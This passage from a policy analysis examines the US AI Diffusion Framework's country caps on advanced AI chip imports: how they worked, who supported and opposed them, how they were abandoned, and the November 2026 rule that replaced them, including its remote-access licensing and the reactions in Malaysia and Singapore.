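| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These ceilings limited the total number of chips a company could have in the country, not the number it could add each quarter. BIS set them to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) illustrates how a country cap works with an imaginary Malaysian cloud company, ABC. If ABC imports 20,000 H100s under ordinary licences in 2025, those chips count towards Malaysia's cap and leave 30,000 for everyone else.

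Early in 2026, BIS approves ABC as a national validated end user. ABC no longer needs a licence for each purchase, and its chips no longer count towards Malaysia's cap. BIS's wording suggests that this includes the 20,000 chips ABC already has. If so, other Malaysian buyers can again import up to 50,000. ABC's ceiling is now about 120,000, so it can buy another 100,000 chips. By 2027, ABC and the other buyers could together have 370,000, and a second approved company could add 320,000.

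The country cap therefore applied only to companies that BIS had not approved. A country with several approved companies could import far more than 50,000 H100-equivalents, but most of the chips would be in data centres that met American security standards.

Both kinds of validated end user had to meet demanding standards. Their data centres needed guards or intrusion detectors, vetted staff and the strictest level of US government cloud security. Companies had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from China, and report their chip holdings to BIS twice a year. They also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in a country outside the top tier.

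Some of the requirements resembled those for governed chips. Companies had to install software and hardware that could "detect and defeat tampering". Applicants for national status had to explain how they would show that their chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach a secure server nearby. If a signal makes the round trip in ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server, because light in glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

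### How better chips change a fixed cap

The cap fixed total TPP, so it would cover fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. Harithas converts the cap into chip counts for three generations of Nvidia hardware.

| Chip | TPP per chip (approximate) | Chips within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 |

Harithas presents this as a cap that shrinks over time, and estimates that it would cover only about 6,400 chips of the kind likely to be on sale in 2027. But fewer chips don't necessarily mean less computing power, since 22,000 B200s can do about as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

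The step from the B200 to the GB300 is different, because most of it comes from counting 4-bit operations. Without sparsity, the GB300 performs roughly 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives 60,000 TPP. At 8 bits it manages about 5,000 trillion, which gives only 40,000. BIS uses the higher score. With the 8-bit score the cap would have covered about 19,750 GB300s, so 4-bit operations account for about three-quarters of the drop from 22,000 to 13,200. (The exact share depends on which versions of the two chips one compares.)

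Four-bit numbers are often accurate enough for running a finished model, but developers have mostly used longer numbers to train models. A country that filled its cap with GB300s would have had about a third less 16-bit computing power than one that filled it with H100s. A buyer that mainly wanted to train models might therefore have done better with the older H100s, if it could afford the extra electricity.

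The cap would also have shrunk relative to leading developers' clusters. BIS set the national ceilings 12 months behind the frontier, so its expectations for the leading clusters can be roughly inferred from them. These were about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. A country's full cap was 42% of the 2025 figure and 16% of the 2026 figure.

That decline may have been intentional, since the framework was meant to keep ordinary buyers behind the frontier. Unlike the computer ceilings of the 1990s, the country cap was to stay the same for three years so that companies could predict it. BIS planned to review later allocations annually.

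### Rewards and penalties

The framework's rewards for good conduct were clearer than its penalties for bad conduct. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement, and a company could get a ceiling more than six times the standard country cap by meeting the security standards. These rewards gave buyers a reason to cooperate, which an ordinary standing restriction does not.

If a company with validated end user status broke the conditions, BIS could revoke that status in one country or worldwide, deny the company chips or licences, and impose other legal penalties. A company that failed to protect its chips against tampering, for example, could lose future supply. BIS didn't say which violations would lead to which penalty, so the penalties did not form a graduated scale.

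No provision on country allocations lowered a country's cap for misconduct. A government that ignored smuggling would have kept its formal allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents, although BIS could have refused individual licences or changed the rule.

The closest thing to a penalty on a country was losing its agreement with the US. If either government ended the agreement, BIS could revoke the status of national validated end users there and stop universal ones from operating there. BIS would presumably also have taken the country off the list for a double cap, cutting its allocation from 100,000 to 50,000. The US could have used this to punish a government for tampering, but the rule didn't specify what conduct would lead the US to end an agreement.

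Even then, the threat would have been weak against a country that had already used its allocation. If it had imported all 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, halving its cap would not have taken away any chips, and it would have had no more ordinary licences to lose before 2028. A company that reached its 320,000 ceiling in early 2027 would have had only replacements to lose for the rest of the year. A supplier that wants to use future deliveries as a penalty needs to spread them out, for example with an annual quota, so that a buyer always has deliveries left to lose.

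## Who supported and who opposed the country caps?

BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule, so the public could comment only after publication. Comments were due on 15 May 2025, the compliance date, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. That left about four months to argue for changes. Of five large American companies that set out their positions in that time, only the AI developer Anthropic wanted to keep the country caps.

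### Governments

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and said the commissioners had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration. Ten EU members were in the top tier. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the other 17, which faced caps and included Poland, Portugal, Austria and Czechia. Members of the parliament scheduled a debate for February but planned no resolution.

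Poland's complaint is known mainly through Microsoft, which agreed with it. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI* (2025) describes a visit to Warsaw to announce a $700 million data-centre expansion with Prime Minister Donald Tusk, and says the rule left leaders of countries like Poland asking why they were in the second tier.

Outside Europe, the caps mattered most to a few countries with big plans for data centres. Harithas expected Malaysia to lose the most. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, nearly half of it suited to the latest AI chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that part could power over a million of them. The country cap of 50,000 would have covered about 4%. India had plans on a similar scale, but more of them came from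 American cloud companies, which could build outside the cap once approved.

The Gulf states' position was less clear-cut. Before the framework, buyers there had needed a licence for any advanced AI chip, so Harithas thought the United Arab Emirates might welcome clearer rules. But the country also had long-term plans to build several gigawatts of data centres. Harithas predicted that India and the Gulf states would accept the caps in public and resent them in private.

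### Companies and Congress

Nvidia sells AI chips, Oracle and Microsoft rent out computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous amounts of it, so all five had money at stake. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" that would do nothing for American security. Oracle's Glueck attacked a leaked draft in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) and the published version in *America Last?* (2025). OpenAI gave its position in Lehane (2025), a submission to the White House on its AI plans, and Anthropic gave its own in *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

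| Company | Country caps | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Drop | Return to earlier policy |
| Oracle (Glueck) | Drop | Withdraw the whole rule, consult the industry and start again |
| Microsoft | Drop | Keep the security standards for data centres, and stop treating allies as second-tier |
| OpenAI (Lehane) | Drop, at least in a larger top tier | Keep three tiers, but reserve the middle one for countries that have failed to stop diversion |
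| Anthropic | Keep | Let countries with good security earn more chips, shrink the small-order exemption and give BIS more money |

The chip industry's trade associations also opposed the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represents makers of chip-making tools, wrote to President Biden to complain before the rule came out, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025).

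A group of Republican senators asked President Trump in April to rescind the rule. They wrote that American companies faced stalled investments and might lose foreign partners for good, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. After the government said it would replace the rule, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked it to keep the incentives for companies to hold most of their frontier training capacity in the US, along with strict security rules for data centres abroad. They were defending the limits on companies, which are separate from the country caps.

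Some public comments raised issues other than the tiers. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, urged BIS to take account of progress in algorithms. As algorithms improve, a developer can train a better model with the same chips, so a cap fixed in TPP gradually allows more capable models even if BIS never raises it.

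### The case for the caps

The security argument for a cap is that it limits the damage when other checks fail. If smugglers bought every chip that one middle-tier country could import under ordinary licences, they would get 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years. Without a cap, the loss would depend entirely on how well BIS vetted each sale.

Country caps are less effective against smugglers who spread their purchases across many countries. If about 150 countries can each import 50,000 chips, together they could import 7.5 million. But most of these countries have few large data centres, so a sudden rush of orders from them would look suspicious.

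Anthropic was more worried about the small orders that were exempt from the caps. An exempt order of 1,700 H100s costs about $40 million. Anthropic cited a Singaporean fraud case over servers worth $390 million, about as much as ten such orders. It also mentioned smugglers who hid processors in a fake baby bump and packed GPUs with live lobsters, and Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales". The baby bump contained ordinary Intel processors rather than AI chips, but the Singapore case is much closer to what the caps were meant to prevent.

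Supporters could also argue that the caps would hardly affect most countries. According to Harithas, only four middle-tier countries had more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity planned. That count probably understates how many would have reached the cap, because the cap of 50,000 H100s corresponds to only about 70 megawatts. Still, most of the 150 middle-tier countries were far from building even that much capacity for AI.

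Countries that wanted more chips than their cap allowed could turn to approved companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, noted in January that approved American companies could keep making large investments in most of the world, and that local firms such as G42 of the United Arab Emirates could also apply for approval. The caps therefore pressed buyers to work with companies that met American security standards, and let them expand if they did.

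Anthropic also made an economic argument for limits. Chips and electrical equipment were scarce, so the industry couldn't build everything it wanted both in the US and abroad. Some foreign governments were offering cheap energy and huge investments, and Anthropic warned that without limits, the US might depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. Like Nvidia, which stood to lose from limits on foreign demand, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it needed chips itself.

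Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave one of the first detailed accounts of the strategy in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). He presents the rule as an attempt to keep the US and its partners ahead, manage security risks and spread useful AI at the same time. Computing power is the source of leverage, and providers from the top tier are supposed to lead abroad.

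Harithas describes much the same mechanism but doubts that it would last. At first, countries would rely on American cloud companies, and leaving would be expensive because they would have to move their data, retrain staff and rewrite programs. But the larger the restricted market became, the more a rival could earn by serving it. On this view, the caps could work well for a few years and still leave the US with less influence in the end. The disagreement is largely about how soon countries could find a good enough alternative, and how much they would pay to avoid depending on Washington.

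### Allies in the middle tier

The caps treated some EU members differently from others, which caused practical problems as well as offence. The licence rules depended on where a company had its headquarters, so a Polish company building a data centre in Berlin would have needed a licence for chips that a German company there could buy freely. The EU's single market is supposed to prevent this kind of difference. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, complained that the US was treating EU members and NATO allies unequally.

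The best reply is that the tiers reflected the risk of chips being diverted, not how friendly a country was to the US. A loyal ally can have weak customs checks, and smugglers will use whichever country is easiest. A middle-tier country could also double its cap by signing an agreement with the US.

But BIS never explained why particular countries fell short, and the list of favoured countries seems to have changed late. Glueck says that Switzerland and Poland were among 20 countries on it in the leaked draft and were gone about two weeks later. That is too short a time for either country's customs checks to have become much worse. Glueck also objected to Israel being in the same tier as Yemen.

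The US could have fixed these problems while keeping country caps. It could have put the whole EU in the top tier, or treated it as a single buyer and let members share the combined total of seventeen caps of 50,000, or 850,000 H100-equivalents. It could also have published the criteria for moving up a tier, so that Poland knew what it had to improve. Harithas suggested an intermediate tier with higher caps for countries that had large investments at stake and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

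The EU later accepted security conditions without a cap. *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* (Bermingham, 2025) reports that the EU agreed in a trade deal that August to import $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt standards to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The deal also covered tariffs, so the EU may not have agreed for the chips alone.

### Would buyers turn to China?

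Microsoft warned that the framework would become a "gift" to China's AI industry. It argued that customers who couldn't count on American chips would look elsewhere, and that China would gain markets as it had with 5G mobile networks. Glueck added that foreign sales would bring Chinese chipmakers money that the Chinese state would otherwise have to provide, and that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

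Glueck also argued that most middle-tier countries would get no chips from approved American cloud companies. A company that used its full 7% in each country would reach the 25% limit for the whole middle tier after about three and a half countries. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* similarly predicted that each company would concentrate on three countries. But 7% was a maximum, so a company could instead have placed 1% in each of 25 countries, and different companies could have chosen different countries. Every country could also import chips under its own cap.

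In the short term, the strongest reply is that China had few chips to spare. Harithas, although critical of the caps, judged Huawei to be one or two generations behind Nvidia and expected China to supply its own companies first. The framework's conditions for approving companies also discouraged buyers from using Chinese equipment.

China could gain influence without exporting chips, though. A week after BIS published the framework, DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that anyone could download. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argues that R1 made it much easier to spread AI around the world. A country short of chips has more reason to use an efficient free model, and in early 2025 some of the best such models were Chinese.

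Harithas thought middle-tier countries might also take a "third way" by pooling their money to develop simpler chips for particular industrial and commercial uses. These chips wouldn't match Nvidia's best, but they would reduce the countries' dependence on both powers. Developing them would take years, and most of the open chip designs the countries might use were at an early stage.

Any country cap tight enough to matter gives buyers some reason to look for alternatives. A cap far above a country's plans has little effect on it, but one at 4% of its plans gives its government and investors a lot to gain from an alternative. Uncertainty about later caps strengthens that incentive, because a data centre takes years to pay for itself and BIS had fixed the caps only until the end of 2027.

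### An advantage for the largest cloud companies

The consultancy SemiAnalysis accused Microsoft of capturing the regulator, putting "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in the headline of *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

Harithas explains how the rule could have helped big American companies at the expense of local ones. Suppose a Malaysian firm borrows heavily to build a data centre. To fill the building with its own chips, the firm has to apply for approval from four US government departments and show that it doesn't depend on Chinese suppliers. Loan payments come due while it waits. An American cloud company with a worldwide approval can move in at once, so the Malaysian firm will probably rent the building to the American company.

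Big cloud companies didn't think the rule benefited them, however. Microsoft wanted the quantity limits removed, and Google asked the government not to place "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, according to Just Security. Glueck rejected the idea that the rule protected companies like Oracle from foreign competition, and wrote that they didn't need the help.

Oracle had a particular reason to object. Harithas thought its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably break the 7% limit. If Oracle spent half of that on H100s at $25,000 each, it would have 130,000 of them in Malaysia and would need nearly 1.9 million worldwide to stay within 7%. A percentage limit is easier to meet for a company that already owns many chips, which may be why SemiAnalysis saw Microsoft as the winner and Oracle as the loser.

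This advantage came mainly from the company approvals, not from the country caps. A cap with no exemptions would have treated Oracle and a Malaysian firm alike, but left much less room to grow. Microsoft's alternative was to drop the caps and keep the security standards. This would have freed Malaysian firms from a fixed ceiling but still favoured companies with experience of meeting such standards.

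### Complexity

Critics gave different figures for the rule's length. Nvidia said it was over 200 pages, Glueck said 168, and Microsoft said 41 in the small type of the Federal Register.

Glueck had more serious complaints, including one about the US government security standard that companies had to meet for worldwide approval. Part of the standard requires a data centre to be in a place under US jurisdiction. If this is read literally, no ordinary data centre in Germany or Malaysia could comply. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, and a longer consultation before publication might have caught it.

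Oracle also disliked tying exports to a company's total computing power. If a company added a million chips in the US to run video games, it could put 70,000 more in Malaysia, although nothing about Malaysia had changed. Glueck argued that a given number of chips in a country is either dangerous or not. The criticism applies to any limit set as a ratio, including the later 50% limit on sales to China, but not to a fixed country cap.

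The cap itself was one of the simpler parts of the framework. Most of the complexity came from the exemptions. BIS could have shortened the rule by cutting them, but the caps would then have blocked harmless purchases and trusted companies.

In May the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that if the US replaced the framework with separate deals, officials would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions without enough staff to handle them. The US might then give away too much, or unintentionally block exports as applications piled up. Harithas argued in the framework's favour that it would reduce the number of licences BIS had to review, which would give the agency more time to catch smugglers.

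### Countries that had done nothing wrong

A country could follow every US export rule and still face the cap. Harithas answered the argument that few middle-tier countries could have competed at the frontier anyway by saying that forbidding someone to try is very different from telling them they were never going to win. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) pointed out that Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 chips in one data centre, twice as many as a whole country could import under the standard cap.

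Glueck thought BIS was regulating the wrong uses of AI chips. Hospitals, banks and game companies use them in cloud data centres, where the operator knows how the chips are used and can't easily lose thousands of them. He argued that BIS should regulate only the clusters large enough to train a frontier model, which governments can find because they use so much electricity.

Supporters of the caps reply that by the time a country has a bad record, the chips are gone. The US cannot recall them from China, and it can't count on a foreign government to notice a shell company before the first shipment leaves. Some of the risk doesn't involve smuggling at all. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Chinese developers could use chips there remotely, and checking that the chips were still in the building would not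 detect this.

OpenAI's proposal would have answered the fairness objection by limiting the middle tier to countries with a history of failing to prevent diversion and giving each a published route back to the top tier. This would have made the middle tier much more like a penalty than it was under the framework. But Lehane didn't say how much diversion would move a country down, or how long the country would have to behave well to move up again.

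Anthropic proposed requiring countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would promise to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. A government that broke these promises could lose access to large data centres.

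Any standing cap meant to prevent harm before it happens is unfair to some innocent countries. Better numbers or a longer list of allies would reduce how many it affects, but wouldn't eliminate the unfairness. A penalty for tampering largely avoids this, as long as the supplier has good evidence of who tampered.

### Predictions that nobody could test

BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody knows whether Malaysia would have bought Huawei chips, whether smuggling would have fallen, or whether American companies would have built more at home. The fact that buyers stayed with Nvidia in early 2025 doesn't strengthen the supporters' case, because buyers had little reason to switch before the caps took effect and even less after the announcement in May.

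The announcement of the caps could itself have had effects. Microsoft reported in February that customers in middle-tier countries were already worried about future supply. Anthropic said in April that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips before the May deadline, and argued that any delay would give them more time. Both effects are plausible, but each company cited evidence that suited its case, and neither gave figures that would separate the framework's effect from the rapid growth in demand for chips.

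Harithas thought the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace and expand the framework, because it fitted an "America First" policy and gave Washington something to bargain with. Three months later, the administration announced that it would drop the framework.

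## How were the caps abandoned, and what took their place?

The country caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Changing the regulations took another 18 months. During that time the US government approved large chip sales to the Gulf states one deal at a time, and drafted and then withdrew a replacement rule. The rule it finally adopted has no country caps.

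### The announcement of May 2025

BIS said it dropped the caps because the framework would have stifled American innovation by burdening companies with new requirements, and would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Microsoft and Oracle had made both complaints. Neither reason concerns whether the caps would have kept chips away from China, so the decision to drop them is not evidence that they would have failed to do so.

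The same day, BIS warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's AI chips and published advice on spotting diversion. It was still worried about China, but now wanted to address that by checking buyers instead of limiting total chip supply.

President Trump arrived in Riyadh on the day of the announcement. Chip sales were a large part of his tour of the Gulf that week, and the caps would have hindered them. The law firm Jenner & Block also noted in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that new restrictions could give the US leverage in trade negotiations. A cap that is the same for every country provides little leverage because it leaves nothing to bargain over.

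### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

A press release can't amend a regulation, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that BIS had still not removed the framework from the Code of Federal Regulations. On paper, a Polish company still needed a licence for a large order of H100s, and Poland still had a cap of 50,000.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's audit office, whether BIS could abandon the caps by press release. Her question concerned the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress has a chance to overturn them. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, that the press release was a rule and that no exception applied, so BIS should have sent it to Congress.

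The decision had little practical force. GAO can't compel an agency to act. Warren had the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, which by Senate custom starts the period for a vote of disapproval. A disapproval would also have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to weigh the risks of compliance themselves. In theory a later administration could have penalised shipments that broke the written rule, although any exporter would have cited BIS's own announcement in its defence.

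When BIS stopped enforcing the framework without formally rescinding it, exporters weren't sure whether an older rule still applied. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country had needed a licence for advanced AI chips wherever in the world they took delivery. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters' questions led BIS to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the rule was still in force. Trade lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) note that this was a Sunday, when BIS rarely publishes anything.

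The doubt had lasted a year, and Quartz (2026) describes the concern that Chinese AI companies had used it to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licences. A BIS spokesperson replied that the requirements had been in place since 2023. The spokesperson was probably right about the law, but a supplier that wants to punish violations needs buyers to know what counts as one. It is hard to justify penalizing an exporter that honestly thought the requirement had lapsed, and a dishonest exporter could now claim to have thought so too.

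### Deals with the Gulf states

Exports of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had required licences since 2023, under rules that predated the framework. The Trump administration made those licences part of larger deals.

In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. In return the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, and to invest in US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

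If all of these chips were GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, 500,000 a year would come to 30 billion TPP, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 times the framework's standard cap, which covered three years rather than one. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the framework let approved American companies build outside the cap. G42's share is a better comparison. At 100,000 GB300s, or 380,000 H100-equivalents, G42 would have exceeded the framework's 2027 ceiling of 320,000 for an approved company in one year.

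The approvals that followed were much smaller than the headline figure.

| Recipient | Approved | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, by September 2025 | 81,900 A100-equivalents, including 21,500 under earlier licences | 26,000 |
| G42 (UAE), November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia), November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |

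(The Microsoft figure assumes that the company converted its chips by TPP.)

Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state, had announced in May that it would start with 18,000 GB300s and buy several hundred thousand chips over five years. The Commerce Department made the November approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements.

Each of the two November approvals equaled about 2.7 standard caps. A company approved under the framework could also have reached that amount, 133,000 H100-equivalents, at some point during 2026. In the first year, the deals therefore gave these two companies roughly what the framework would have given them if they had met its security standards. However, they got it through talks between governments instead of a published test that any qualified company could apply to take.

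Deliveries are harder to track than approvals. Microsoft had the first 21,500 A100-equivalents in place by the autumn of 2025, but BIS keeps licence details confidential. Nobody publishes a running total for either country, although BIS had planned to do so under the framework.

The reported UAE agreement sets an annual quota, so the US can always threaten to withhold the next year's deliveries as a penalty. But halting deliveries would also put US interests at risk, because four-fifths of the chips are for American companies and Emirati investments are supposed to pay for data centres in the US. The Emirati government might therefore reasonably doubt that the US would do it over a tampered rack. The US could limit the harm to itself by cutting only G42's share.

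### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in late February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March. According to press reports, it would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere and placed more conditions on larger purchases.

Orders of up to about 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a simple review. Companies building larger clusters would have needed clearance before applying, and might have had to accept visits from American officials. If more than 200,000 GB300s were going to one company in one country, the host government would have had to make security promises and invest in American AI.

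These steps were looser than the framework's limits. A thousand GB300s are about 3,800 H100-equivalents, more than twice what a buyer could have imported each year without a licence under the framework. The top step started at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, about 15 times the standard cap, and the draft reportedly set conditions at that level instead of a ceiling.

The draft set requirements by quantity, not by conduct, so it wasn't a scale of penalties. Buyers would still have known in advance what the US expected at each quantity, which they don't under individual deals. The Commerce Department had said it wanted to formalise the approach in its Gulf agreements, and the draft looks like an attempt to do that. After the withdrawal, the US kept deciding large sales licence by licence, under rules that mostly dated from 2023. The main addition was the January 2026 policy on H200s for China.

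### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual because export controls are BIS's own job. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, links the rule to pressure on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after press reports that his department had ignored smuggling. The rule came out on the day President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with President Xi.

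It did three things that matter here.

First, it formally removed most of the framework, including the caps, the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster lists an exemption for chip manufacturing among the few parts that survived. A Polish or Indian company can now generally buy any number of H100s without a licence, unless it has a parent in an embargoed country or plans to rent a lot of computing power to companies from such a country.

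Second, because of the risk of diversion, it added the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with the exemption for American companies. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The US could therefore use the requirement as a penalty, imposing it quickly on a sixth country if that country's government ignored smuggling.

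The new rule seems to be stricter than the framework for small buyers in the five countries. A Malaysian university could have bought 100 H100s without a licence under the framework's small-order exemption, but it apparently needs a licence now.

Third, the rule restricts remote access. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country more than 12 million TPP. BIS will review applications case by case. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, doesn't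 need a licence.

The threshold is low, at about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, and 200 GB300s would fit in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks with room to spare. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete the 10²⁶ operations that the framework used to identify frontier models. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings.

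The licence requirement also continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers, the operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. The US is thus claiming a right to restrict how people use chips that are already abroad, and a supplier of governed chips would have to claim much the same right.

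### A threat to future supply

Some data centres were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule came out. To continue, they must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that they will otherwise "face future export restrictions".

This is the closest the US has come to restricting supply to penalize buyers for how they use chips they already have. The operator can avoid the penalty by changing its conduct, and it has a number and a date to go by.

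The warning does not specify how large the penalty would be. One operator might rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company and another 80,000, and both would face the same four-word warning. BIS could refuse the first a single licence and blacklist the second, blacklist both, or do nothing to either. Neither operator can work out what penalty to expect, and the larger one cannot tell how much it would reduce that penalty by cutting its Chinese business from 80,000 chips to 8,000. The threat therefore gives an operator already well over the threshold no clear reason to reduce its violation unless it is willing to end it.

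The threat's effect also depends on the operator's plans. Suppose one company has 20,000 chips, all rented to Chinese customers on long contracts, and no plans to expand. It would lose almost nothing until the chips needed replacing. Another company, with 5,000 chips in place and 50,000 on order, would lose most of its planned business. The threat might therefore matter least to the company that rents the most chips to Chinese customers. BIS could still put pressure on that company with a restriction broad enough to cover other goods, such as spare parts and networking equipment.

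Punishing these operators for what they did before November may also be unfair, because they made their contracts when BIS's published view was that renting out computing power was legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. A court might object to such penalties, and other buyers would learn that following today's rules won't necessarily protect them. The 90-day period avoids much of this problem if BIS acts only on what operators do after it ends.

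BIS used a harsher penalty almost at once. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that on 24 November it blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed International and six related firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they were involved in diverting advanced hardware. BIS acted on this suspicion while American and Singaporean authorities were still investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

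Blacklisting a company in this way denies it almost all chips but leaves the rest of the country's supply alone. This is easier for the US to carry out than cutting a whole country's supply, because fewer innocent buyers lose chips. It works less well when the government is behind the violation, since it can set up another company.

### Reactions in the five countries

Malaysia had the most to lose. Mustaffa reports that it approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35% of all the investment it approved.

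The Malaysian government mostly cooperated. Even before the rule, it was considering a law that would let it monitor how data centres use high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Two days after BIS filed the rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

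After the Megaspeed blacklisting, Malaysia's investment agency was to tell data centres not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services. American law alone would have stopped the firms from getting new chips. Malaysia's instruction could also stop them from using chips they already have, if those chips are in other companies' buildings. A supplier country therefore needs the host government's help to cut firms off from chips already installed abroad.

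On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes Anwar describing a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the US. The November rule mainly covers chips entering data centres, so he may have been referring to a separate part of the trade negotiations.

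Singapore was more defensive. A government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Two ministries said they were studying the measure (AsiaOne, 2026, *US chip export control*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later called American claims that Singapore had excess capacity "misguided and wrong". Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil seem to have said much less in public.

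Investors had also reacted before the rule came out. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, quotes bankers who said that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped by 13 November. BIS didn't file the rule until three days later, so the cause must have been the smuggling investigations and the expectation of new controls.

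Once the rule was out, investors became more selective. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centres, told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers could struggle to find funding, though investors had not pulled out. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The former manager said operators may have signed up early for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients.

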